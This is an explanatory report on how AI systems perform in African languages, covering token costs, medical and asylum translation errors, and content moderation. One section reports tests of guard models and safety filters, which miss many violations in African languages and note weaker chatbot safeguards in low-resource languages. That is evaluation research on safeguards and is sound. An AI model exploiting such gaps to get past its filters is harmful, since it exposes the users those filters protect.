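"All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights", from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, has 12 words in English and seven in Zulu (*Bonke abantu bazalwa bekhululekile belingana ngesithunzi nangamalungelo*). The table shows the sentence's estimated token count in five languages, which is its number of words multiplied by GPT-5's average tokens per word in each language.

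| Language | Words | Tokens per word | Estimated tokens | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 1.22 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 10 | 1.87 | 19 | 1.3 |
| Zulu | 7 | 2.75 | 19 | 1.3 |
| Yoruba | 13 | 2.26 | 29 | 2.0 |
| Amharic | 10 | 8.97 | 90 | 6.1 |

By the paper's method, Zulu text costs 2.3 times as much to process as English, and Yoruba text 1.9 times as much. But in this sentence Yoruba costs more than Zulu, because it spreads the meaning over many short words. One sentence can't give a reliable ratio, and the Zulu count is probably too low because several of the words are long. Still, the example shows that counting tokens per word exaggerates the cost of languages with long words.

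At the paper's listed GPT-5 price of $10 per million output tokens, writing the sentence a thousand times would cost about 15 cents in English and 90 cents in Amharic. The difference is trivial for one user but not for a large service. In the paper's example, a chat service handles a million queries a month, with 1,000 words in each query and each reply. The paper estimates the yearly bill at $183,000 in English and $1.35 million in Amharic, though at the ratio in the table, the Amharic bill would be about $1.1 million.

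Extra tokens also make replies slower, because a model writes one token at a time. At 60 tokens a second, a 200-word reply in English takes about four seconds. The same reply in Amharic would take about 25 seconds.

The extra tokens also use up the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones. An advice service for farmers that puts crop guides and weather forecasts into the prompt would have to leave out much more in Amharic. Many newer models have larger windows, which reduces the problem, but developers still pay for every token they put in the prompt.

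### What newer tokenizers and lower prices change

Newer tokenizers have reduced token counts most for Amharic. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 needed 11.9 tokens per Amharic word, while Google's for Gemma 4 needs 3.0. With Gemma 4, the human-rights sentence would take about 30 tokens in Amharic and 15 in English, a ratio of two instead of six.

Progress has been smaller for African languages written in Latin script. With GPT-4's tokenizer, they averaged 2.3 times as many tokens per word as English. The ratio is 1.8 with GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.0 with Gemma 4's, so the best tokenizer for Amharic is not the best for Hausa.

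A larger vocabulary helps only if it includes the script the text is written in. Text in N'Ko, an alphabet used for Bambara and related languages, takes 8.6 to 8.9 times as many tokens per word as English with ten of the 11 tokenizers, including Gemma 4's, which has the largest vocabulary. Qwen 3's tokenizer has a much smaller vocabulary but a lower ratio, 6.0. The main results leave out Claude and Gemini because Anthropic and Google do not publish their tokenizers.

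Lower prices reduce the bill in every language but leave the cost ratio between languages unchanged. By the paper's estimates, the imaginary chat service would cost $49,500 a year in Amharic and $20,100 in English with Gemma 4. The Amharic cost is about a quarter of what the English service would cost with GPT-5. Most providers charge in dollars, so a weaker local currency can cancel some of the savings. According to the paper, the naira fell from 900 to 1,360 to the dollar between January 2024 and June 2026, which would raise a Nigerian developer's bill in naira by 51% at constant dollar prices.

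The study counts tokens, so it can't show how many services developers have abandoned because of the cost. The languages with the highest costs also don't always have the worst output. Across 15 languages, the paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between the token ratio and GPT-4o's accuracy. Wolof is fairly cheap to process, but GPT-4o averaged only 37% on three tests in the language, compared with 59% in Amharic.

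The paper concludes from this that developers can switch to a model with a cheaper tokenizer without a predictable loss of accuracy. But comparing languages within one model can't show how two models differ. A developer in Addis Ababa would still have to test whether Gemma 4's Amharic is as good as GPT-5's before switching to save money.

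## What happens when health, asylum and public services rely on these systems?

The damage from a wrong answer or translation depends on where people use it. In health care, the evidence is mainly errors measured in tests. In asylum cases, lawyers and translators have documented harm to particular people, though mostly speakers of languages from outside Africa. In farming and education, test scores point to a risk but don't show what happens to users.

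### Medical exam questions

Before their fine-tuning experiments, Alhanai and colleagues tested existing models on their translated medical exam questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-4o, the best model they tested, answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Language | College medicine | Clinical knowledge | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 89.8 | 60.2 |
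| Shona | 76.9 | 80.4 | 53.0 |
| Northern Sotho | 66.5 | 72.5 | 50.0 |
| Tswana | 63.6 | 71.3 | 48.8 |
| Amharic | 67.1 | 70.6 | 51.2 |
| Southern Sotho | 67.1 | 69.4 | 47.6 |
| Tsonga | 60.1 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Igbo | 58.4 | 63.0 | 44.0 |
| Bambara | 38.2 | 40.0 | 32.5 |

GPT-4o got one in ten clinical knowledge questions wrong in English, two in ten in Shona and six in ten in Bambara. The virology scores are less useful for measuring the language gap because the model did poorly on those questions even in English.

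The Economist brought this benchmark to a wider audience in March 2026. According to Startmag's *If you don't speak English, it's better not to ask the AI*, the article began with a pregnant woman who asks a model about swollen legs. In English, the model might warn her about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but in Swahili it would be more likely to tell her not to worry. *Top AI models underperform in languages other than English* (Bennett, 2026) identifies Alhanai and colleagues' paper as the research behind the article. But their benchmark does not include Swahili and has only multiple-choice questions, so the pregnancy example must come from elsewhere. The example describes a plausible risk, but the benchmark does not show that any patient received such advice.

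The benchmark also tested models from 2024 and earlier, and the best ones have improved since. *HealMed* (2026) gave 14 models medical questions in nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu, after two medical experts had checked every translation. These are average scores across its six sets of exam and inference questions:

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
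| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8 | 84.7 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 70.8 | 61.3 | 49.8 |
| MedGemma 27B (open, medical) | 76.9 | 60.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open) | 77.0 | 45.3 | 25.7 |

The three commercial models, all since superseded, lost less than five points in Swahili and six to ten in Zulu. *HealMed* reports smaller gaps for commercial models, 1.9 to 5.5 points, because it averages Swahili and Zulu with Thai, in which models do much better.

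MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, scored six points higher than Gemma 3 in English but nine points lower in Zulu. A clinic that chose between them by their English medical scores could end up with the worse model for Zulu-speaking patients. Some of the lowest scores reflect a failure to answer. On one exam that allowed only 32 tokens per reply, Qwen2.5 got 9% right in Zulu, well below chance.

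Written answers had more visible problems. Across ten models, a language model judge found faulty medical terms in half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones. 31% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages. GPT-5.4 was an exception, scoring as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others. The judge's assessments of Zulu terminology deserve some caution because it was also a language model.

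### Models that run without the internet

A clinic with an unreliable internet connection may need a small model that runs on its own computer. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested five such models in English and Hausa with 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. One question described a child with malaria who could not drink, a sign that calls for urgent referral. Another asked whether a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months could stop the six-month treatment.

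Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial answer, 0 for one that was wrong, missing or unintelligible, and −1 for a harmful one. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A large commercial model from Google averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answers in either.

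Gabriel and colleagues describe the small models as harmful on average in Hausa, but many useless answers can also produce an average near zero. One medical model gave no reply to most Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. A patient would notice those failures immediately. A fluent answer that recommends the wrong drug is more dangerous because the patient may follow it.

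The share of harmful answers is uncertain. The first count was 38% in Hausa and 5% in English, but the two raters disagreed about what counted as harm. One rated a garbled reply to an emergency as harmful because the patient would not learn to seek help, while the other generally did not. The team then counted garbled replies as harmful only in emergencies, which lowered the Hausa figure to 25%. The study covered only 128 responses, and most of the small models date from 2024. Still, the second rater also found a large difference in Hausa, with averages of 0.18 for the small models and 2.00 for the commercial one.

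AI models can diagnose patients less accurately even in a language close to English. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), Llama 3.1 diagnosed 80% of cases correctly in standard English and 65% in Nigerian Pidgin. A model built for Nigerian languages fell from 85% to 55%. All the scores are multiples of five, so the test may have had 20 cases. If so, the larger drop amounts to six cases.

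### Health rumours and recorded consultations

Checking a health claim takes three steps: finding a relevant document, picking out the sentences that bear on the claim, and deciding whether they support it. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on each step in ten African languages and English, using health claims based on World Health Organization articles.

For the second step, they scored each program from 0 to 1 on how highly it ranked the right sentences. The best score was 0.79 in English, 0.54 in Swahili and 0.29 in Yoruba. The gap was smaller for news and cultural topics, probably because health articles use more specialised words. If an automatic fact-checker misses the sentence about chloroquine, it will have to assess a rumour about the drug without that evidence.

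AfriqueQwen-14B, an open model adapted to African languages, judged about a third of the health claims correctly, no better than guessing among the three possible labels. But it did just as badly in English, so it was probably failing to follow the task. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its average score in African languages from 34% to 77% in the most favourable comparison. The difference between languages was clearer after fine-tuning, when accuracy on health claims reached 66% in Swahili and 65% in English, but only 47% in Wolof and 45% in Twi.

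Systems that transcribe medical consultations would probably make more errors in real clinics than in tests on scripted speech. In *AfriVox*, Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026) built a health speech collection, AfriVox-Medical, from written conversations between doctors and patients. Native speakers translated the conversations and read them aloud, and the test set has about 37 hours of these recordings. People reading from a script speak more clearly than a patient in pain in a crowded clinic.

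Across the wider benchmark, general models that accept speech often paraphrased what they heard, and some answered questions that nobody had asked in the recording. Dedicated speech recognisers instead sometimes repeated text or filled silences with unrelated words. Awobade and colleagues recommend dedicated recognisers for medical and legal records, where the exact words matter. Several of these researchers work for Intron, whose own recogniser did well in the comparison, but the advice is sensible because a paraphrase of "I stopped taking the tablets on Tuesday" could easily leave out the day.

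### What clinics have tried

The strongest field evidence comes from AI Consult, a tool that largely avoids the language problem. Michigan Public (2026) describes a randomised trial of the tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, with nearly 10,000 patient encounters. Half of the clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, typed their notes into a computer, where GPT-4o checked their work. One of them, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her refer an infant who turned out to have a heart condition.

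In earlier use across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, but patients did not report significantly better outcomes. A clinical officer can speak Swahili with the patient and write the notes in English, so the model may never have to understand or write Swahili. Good results in this setting therefore can't show that a chatbot would be safe for patients to use directly in Swahili.

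Larger deployments are on the way. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, beginning in Rwanda, The Borgen Project reported. A Rwandan study funded by the foundation acknowledges that real consultations often involve more back-and-forth than its test did. In *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*, Hu asks researchers to measure health outcomes in real use. For the Rwandan clinics, that would mean recording which language people used and comparing results between languages.

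### Asylum claims

Documented harm from machine translation is clearest in asylum cases, where one mistranslated word can make an applicant's story seem inconsistent. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a survivor of domestic violence who called the abuser *mi jefe*, colloquial Spanish for "my father". An AI system translated it as "my boss", and the authorities at first denied the claim. The Lowy Institute cites an Afghan woman whose claim failed after a system changed "I" to "we". Respond supplies human translators and so has an interest in publicising such cases, but any Spanish speaker can easily confirm the *mi jefe* error.

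Comparable published cases in Tigrinya, Somali or Amharic are harder to find, but they may not be rare. Applicants may never learn that a machine translated their words. In 2019, the news organisation ProPublica found that US immigration officials had been told to use Google Translate when vetting refugees' social media, according to Context. A refugee turned down because of a bad translation of an old post would have had little chance of finding out why.

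*MaTIAS* (De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that staff in seven Belgian asylum reception centres used to send residents translated WhatsApp messages about appointments, house rules and repairs. Language experts had found the Tigrinya and Somali translations weak in mid-2025, before the tool went into use. In March 2026, one expert per language assessed 40 of the messages that staff had sent. The Somali translations were acceptable, though some took effort to understand. The Tigrinya translations often lost the core meaning of the message, and De Wilde and colleagues judged them too poor to use.

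Human interpreters can fail in a similar way. Muhamed Drame, a Mauritanian asylum seeker in Arizona, speaks the Mauritanian variety of Fulani, but the interpreter for his written statement spoke the Guinean one, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Language access failure leads to denial for Mauritanian asylum seeker*. Drame noticed mistakes in the statement and wrote another in French, but the court received both. The judge denied the claim, citing inconsistencies between his written and spoken accounts. A translation system that offers "Fulani" as one language could repeat this error for every applicant whose variety it handles badly.

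### What the rules allow

The UN refugee agency's handbook says that applicants should have a competent interpreter, as EIN, a British immigration law site, notes. British rules require the government to pay for one when necessary, particularly at the main asylum interview, according to a letter from Lord Katz to the House of Lords. Staff in immigration detention can use translation devices in some circumstances and can reach telephone interpreters at any hour.

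In November 2025, the British Home Office did not use AI for interpreting or translation but was studying products that do, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). PI4J, an interpreters' group, objected that the plans covered border control, visas and passports as well as asylum. In another answer in April 2026, Norris confirmed that the department did not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews either, and said that applicants receive no details of the tools caseworkers use (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

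The department has, however, tested AI summaries of asylum interviews. It removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were so flawed, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). The group campaigns against such uses of AI, but makes a fair point that nobody outside the department knows how the errors were spread across languages. If an interpreter's English was hesitant or unclear, a summary could turn a small ambiguity into a firm statement.

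### Farm advice and school questions

In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, Chair (2026) argues that a service holds people to "unequal standards" if it works well in English but gives misleading answers in Shona, Hausa or Zulu. Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, applies the argument to clinics, farming and public services. The article makes a case for testing deployed services but includes no evaluations of them, so it does not measure harm.

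The Hub plans to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, which Chair expects to bring word error rates close to 10%. That would be a large improvement for most of them. But at a 10% error rate, only 28% of 12-word sentences would contain no mistakes if errors fell at random. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share would be higher, and many mistakes would be harmless. But a farmer who asks by phone how much pesticide to mix needs the system to recognize the product's name and reply with the right quantity.

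Schools face a similar problem when choosing a model. Cohere Labs' *NILEAGI-SUB* tested small models on Swahili school questions, and the best scored about 27 points higher than the worst. A version of Qwen adapted to African languages beat the ordinary version by about 15 points, although the two also received differently formatted prompts. A regional version of another model, Tiny Aya, scored barely higher than the global one, so a label such as "for Africa" is a poor reason to buy a product. The test measures whether models answer correctly, so a school would still have to find out whether pupils learn more with them.

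### Why the mistakes go unnoticed

When a caseworker and a Tigrinya-speaking applicant communicate through machine translation, often neither can read both languages, so neither can check the English against the Tigrinya. Fluent wording makes errors even harder to notice, because people often take clumsy wording as a warning, and models write smooth English even when they mistranslate.

In the Belgian trial, Tigrinya was among the languages staff used most, and residents' feedback on the tool was very positive. Yet the expert who read the Tigrinya messages found that many had lost their meaning. Staff had collected the feedback, and people who depend on a centre for housing may hesitate to criticise it. Residents also had no way of knowing what a message was supposed to say. A resident who missed an appointment because of a garbled message would have looked unreliable.

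### Is a poor translation better than none?

Defenders of machine translation reply that the alternative is often no interpreter at all. This argument is serious because going without one can be deadly. Reviewers in England identified a lack of interpreters as a factor in the deaths of 16 children whose cases they examined in 2024–25, according to the Professional Interpreters' Alliance's *Lack of interpreters contributed to deaths of 16 children last year* (2025). In the United States, the ACLU of Florida says the government routinely denies asylum seekers the language help they need.

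The case for using imperfect translation is strongest for simple messages in languages that a system translates reasonably well. A Somali speaker in a Belgian centre is probably better off with an imperfect notice about a broken boiler than with one in Dutch. The case is much weaker for Tigrinya, because when a translation loses the meaning of a message, staff still believe that the resident has been told. A resident who received the notice in Dutch would at least look for help.

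The alternative to machine translation also depends partly on policy. British law already entitles asylum applicants to an interpreter when they need one, so machine translation in an interview should be compared with a competent human interpreter. If a department uses machine translation to save money, it may hire fewer interpreters, and the alternative then becomes no interpreter because the department adopted the machine.

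Human review is the best-supported safeguard, although much of the evidence comes from researchers building test sets. It can catch errors that matter even in translations that look nearly perfect. Experts rated the original machine translations in *HealMed* above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness, yet their corrections changed models' Zulu scores by an average of 5.8 points, up or down. That is about as much as GPT-5.4's score dropped from English to Zulu.

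An automatic metric can help speakers choose which sentences to check most carefully. For *AfrIFact*, Azime and colleagues used SSA-COMET, the learned metric for African languages, to pick out human translations that scored below 0.6, then asked speakers to revise or flag them. The metric picked out some good translations by mistake, but it helped them find weak ones. A public service could do the same with machine translations, though the metric is unreliable in languages it was not trained on. The reviewer must also be able to read both languages, because a caseworker who checks only the English can remove a confusing summary but can't tell when a clear one is wrong.

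Back-translation is a cheaper check that needs no speaker. The official has the machine translate its own output back into English and compares the result with the original message. This can expose a gross error, such as Whitehall turning into a white wall. But models translate out of African languages better than into them, so a system may produce correct-looking English from a few key words in its own broken Tigrinya, even though a Tigrinya speaker could not have understood the message. Back-translation may also miss an ambiguity. If the system writes the Yoruba word for "vehicle" without accents, as *oko*, and translates it back as "vehicle", the official won't know that the reader could take it to mean "farm".

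Restricting what people use a translation system for limits the damage from its errors. The Belgian centres used theirs only for simple one-way messages, told staff never to include personal data and left sensitive conversations to other language services. Those limits kept bad Tigrinya translations out of asylum interviews, but they did not make the Tigrinya messages readable. To avoid sending unreadable messages, a centre also needs to test the tool with speakers of each language before using it, and restrict it to the languages it translates well. Staff could then keep using it for Somali notices and ask an interpreter to handle the Tigrinya ones.

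## Do content moderation and safety filters work in African languages?

Social media platforms and chatbots screen text with classifiers, which are programs that estimate the probability that a post or reply breaks a rule, such as a ban on threats. If the probability is above a threshold the company has set, the software blocks the text or sends it to a human moderator. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and few such examples exist in African languages.

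A classifier can miss a harmful post or remove a harmless one. Lowering the threshold for removing posts catches more harmful ones but also removes more harmless ones, so a company can't fix a weak classifier by making it stricter.

### When translation comes before screening

A company with no labelled examples in Swahili can translate each post into English and screen the translation, but translation errors can then cause moderation errors. *Nitakupiga kesho* means "I will hit you tomorrow", while *nitakupigia kesho* usually means "I will phone you tomorrow". If the system translates the second as the first, the classifier flags a harmless message as a threat, and the opposite mistake lets a threat through. Even a perfect English classifier would make both errors, because it receives only the translation.

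Suppose a platform translates 10,000 posts into English before screening them, and 100 of the posts are harmful. The translation makes 20% of the harmful posts look harmless and 2% of the harmless ones look harmful. The platform's classifier then flags 90% of the posts that look harmful in English and 1% of those that look harmless.

| | Posts written in English | Posts translated into English |
|---|---|---|
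| Harmful posts caught | 90 | 72 |
| Harmful posts missed | 10 | 28 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 99 | 275 |

Most of the extra false alarms come from the 198 harmless posts that translation made look harmful. Harmful posts are rare, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more wrong flags than right ones. Researchers usually combine the three counts into an F1 score, as Ortiz Suarez and colleagues did for language identifiers:

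F1 = 100 × 2C / (2C + M + W)

C is the number of harmful posts caught, M is the number missed, and W is the number of harmless posts wrongly flagged. In this example, translation lowers the F1 score from 62 to 32.

An accurate translation can also hide a threat. Some Kenyans have used *madoadoa* ("stains") as a hostile name for people who live outside their ethnic group's home area. A literal translation of a call to remove the *madoadoa* appears to be about cleaning.

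### Testing chatbot filters with UbuntuGuard

Chatbot developers often use a guard model, a language model that checks conversations for violations. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these models work in ten African languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja (also called Chichewa), Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

The data is based on questions that 155 professionals in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, had written for a Google project to provoke bad answers. One question concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in the country concerned. The rules therefore address African concerns, but no African expert wrote them. Other language models then wrote one conversation in which the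 chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into the African languages.

The team used eight guard models and seven general-purpose models to classify whether the chatbot had broken the rules in each conversation. The table shows F1 scores for nine of the 15 models, rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | All in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Both in an African language |
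|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B (guard) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B (guard) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B (guard) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (guard) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (guard) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 3.1 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

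Every model except PolyGuard did worse in African languages than in English. Qwen had the highest English score, 98.56, but lost 25 points when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language.

Some of these scores are worse than they look. The team made the conversations in pairs, so about half of them probably break the rules. If so, a model that flagged every conversation would score 67, the same as CultureGuard. CultureGuard missed fewer violations in African languages than in English, so its score must have fallen by 20 points because it flagged many more harmless conversations. NeMoGuard's score of 1.41 means that it made the opposite mistake and caught almost no violations.

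NeMoGuard and Llama Guard 3 were at a disadvantage even in English because they apply their own fixed lists of forbidden subjects. Bad advice about smoking, for example, can break a rule written for Nigeria without falling under any subject on those lists.

Most models did better when the rules stayed in English, but the quality of the translated rules may explain much of the difference. An automatic check gave the Igbo conversations an average of 92 out of 100 for translation quality and the Igbo rules only 43. The team removed the worst translations, but rules written by a Zulu speaker might still work better than machine-translated ones, so the result doesn't show that English is the best language for a Zulu chatbot's rules.

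The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the smaller one when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training had fitted the larger model too closely to English. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary gpt-oss models lack the extra training and showed the same pattern, with the smaller one scoring 75.36 and the larger 64.61. These results are also evidence against the paper's broader suggestion that larger models are safer in African languages.

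Error rates also varied by language. When both texts were in the language being tested, a subset of the models misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Guessing would get about half wrong. The Nyanja figure is imprecise because only 39 test conversations remained after the team removed bad translations.

Translation errors may account for part of the drop from English. If a mistranslation makes a violation look harmless, a guard model that judges the translated text correctly is marked wrong. The team kept only pairs of rules and conversations in which both scored above 70 for translation quality. It chose that cut-off after four volunteers had read 20 pairs each, in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, and nobody checked whether it suited the other six languages. But guard models could do worse in practice than on this test, because real users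 write slang, misspell words and mix languages. Other researchers have also found chatbots' built-in safeguards weaker in low-resource languages.

### Facebook during the war in Ethiopia

UbuntuGuard tests whether a chatbot's replies follow rules, but social media platforms have to judge what people write to and about each other. The best-known moderation failure in Africa happened during the war in northern Ethiopia from November 2020 to November 2022.

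In October 2021, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, of links with the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. Users called him a snake. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). Global Witness' *Africa* reports that Facebook's moderators had not removed either of the posts at issue by then. Meareg's son, Abrham Meareg, says he had begged the company to take them down.

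Internal documents leaked by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen showed that the company had too few moderators who spoke Ethiopia's languages, according to Amnesty International Canada. Haugen told the US Senate in 2021 that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's six main languages. At the time, Meta listed Amharic and Oromo as the Ethiopian languages in which it automatically detected hate speech. Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, was not on the list, so Facebook depended on users to report Tigrinya posts and on moderators to read them.

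Facebook also approved all 12 advertisements containing Amharic hate speech that Global Witness, the legal nonprofit Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen submitted in a 2022 test. The testers withdrew the advertisements before publication. The test was small, and a platform may screen advertisements differently from posts. Outsiders can't tell how much hate speech Meta missed in Amharic, Oromo or Tigrinya without the company's error rates for each language.

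Better classifiers would not have fixed how Facebook handled posts it already knew about. Gathimba cites an internal document as evidence that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing posts, because removal could reduce the activity its profits depend on. Ethiopian groups that reported posts through a special channel complained that Facebook responded slowly, and one recalled staff saying they were not "arbiters of truth". Meta has said that it employs people with local knowledge and keeps improving its detection of harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya.

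Removing too many posts would also have been harmful. In 2021, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, cited experts who said Ethiopian media hardly covered the areas affected by the war and people used Facebook to share news about them. A classifier that treated every mention of killing as incitement would have removed many of those reports. Meta also says governments can ask it to restrict posts they believe break local law, an option that only one side has in a civil war.

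### Swahili posts before an election

Less evidence exists on Swahili moderation. Before Kenya's 2022 election, Global Witness and Foxglove submitted ten examples of hate speech to Facebook as advertisements, each in Swahili and English. Facebook approved all the Swahili versions. It first rejected three of the English ones over grammar and profanity, then approved them after small corrections.

The English results suggest that a lack of Swahili data was not the only problem. If Facebook also approved the same statements in English, its system may have failed to recognise Kenyan ethnic insults in any language, or its review of advertisements may have been weak. Ten examples are too few to show whether moderation was worse in Swahili. A larger test would also need posts in Sheng, a fast-changing urban slang that mixes Swahili, English and other Kenyan languages.

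### The lawsuits in Kenya

In December 2022, Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society organisation, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court. Facebook posts had falsely accused Fisseha, an Amnesty International adviser, of working for the Tigrayan party. The plaintiffs chose Kenya because Meta's main moderation centre for Africa was then in Nairobi, run by the outsourcing company Sama.

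According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the claimants want Meta to employ enough moderators in the relevant languages and set up a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* reports that they also want Facebook's algorithm to demote incitement, starting with the emergency steps the company took after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Such steps can include slowing all fast-spreading posts, which doesn't require software that understands Amharic.

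Meta argued that Kenya's High Court had no authority over it because it had no employees in Kenya, its moderation contract there had ended in March 2023, and Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. The court rejected these arguments in April 2025 and asked for a bench of at least three judges, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). It did not decide whether Facebook contributed to the murder, and it left for trial the question of whether Meta's systems discriminate between regions. A ruling that they do could make weaker moderation in African languages a breach of Kenya's constitution.

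Meta then took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*. Meta also opposes the claimants' request to add new evidence, and the High Court scheduled a hearing on that request for 12 November 2026. The trial had not started almost four years after the case began.

Moderators brought two other cases. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over pay, working conditions and poor mental health support. In March 2023, another 183 moderators sued over their dismissal after Meta decided to close the Nairobi centre. Meta replied that it had not employed them, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases continue. A judge was due to rule on them on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks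 Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation in November 2026.

These employment cases won't show how accurate the moderation was. But where classifiers are weak, a platform depends more on people who can read the language, and it is likely to lose them if the work damages their health.

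### Which languages are ready for safety tests?

Developers can't measure these failures without test sets. In their readiness report for Masakhane, Azime and colleagues asked which African languages should come first in future AI safety benchmarks, and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Nyanja, Somali, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu |
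| Mostly ready | 10 | Tswana, Tumbuka, Twi, West Central Oromo, Xhosa |
| Emerging | 33 | Akan, Ewe, Fon, Luganda, Luo, Tigrinya, Wolof |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

The last class contains every language outside FLORES-200 except Nigerian Pidgin, which is classed as fully ready. The other languages are ranked by the amount of text in FineWeb2, Gemini's scores for translation into the language, the number of speakers, and whether the language is spoken in a country with a national AI policy.

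None of these criteria measures safety. A language can be "fully ready" even if no classifier detects threats in it, so the label means only that researchers could start building a test. The policy criterion is especially weak. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries have a national AI policy, but 41 of the 57 African languages in FLORES-200 have speakers in at least one of those 12. A policy also doesn't show that anyone in the country moderates content or tests models.

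Translation quality is a more sensible criterion, because researchers often build safety tests by machine-translating English ones, but the classes did not predict how well machine translation worked for UbuntuGuard. Three-quarters of the test pairs in Igbo, a "fully ready" language, failed the translation check, while all the pairs in Akan and Ewe, which are only "emerging", passed. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped Tumbuka, a "mostly ready" language, because its translated conversations averaged 0.38 out of 100. A score that low may reflect a processing failure, and the check relied on a language model that may score some of these languages inaccurately.

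The ranking also favours languages that models already handle fairly well. Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya were all important in the Ethiopian war, but they fall into three different classes. A team that started with the "fully ready" languages would test Amharic and leave out Tigrinya, which Facebook's automatic detection also left out. The risk of violence and the number of people using a platform in the language would be better criteria than the amount of web text for deciding where tests are most urgent. Tigrinya speakers could label a few hundred real posts without waiting for machine translation to improve.

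## Does language technology protect or erode linguistic diversity?

People usually stop passing a language on to their children when another one is more useful for school, work and public life. Language technology could slow this by giving small languages new uses, or speed it up by improving faster for larger languages. Researchers have predicted both, but there is hardly any direct evidence of what is happening in Africa.

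### Two predictions

Those who expect technology to help argue that people keep using a language if they can do more with it. A Dagbani speaker in northern Ghana who can search the web and dictate messages in Dagbani has less reason to switch to English, and young people may respect a language more if it works on their phones. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) quotes a definition of this goal, "digital language equality", in which every language has the technological support and "situational context" it needs to survive and prosper. The context matters because a Dagbani keyboard is of little use at an office that accepts forms only in English.

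The paper also cites Paullada's objection that Western writing on endangered languages "uncritically" treats new technology for them as a social good. Some communities don't want outside companies to turn their language data into a commodity.

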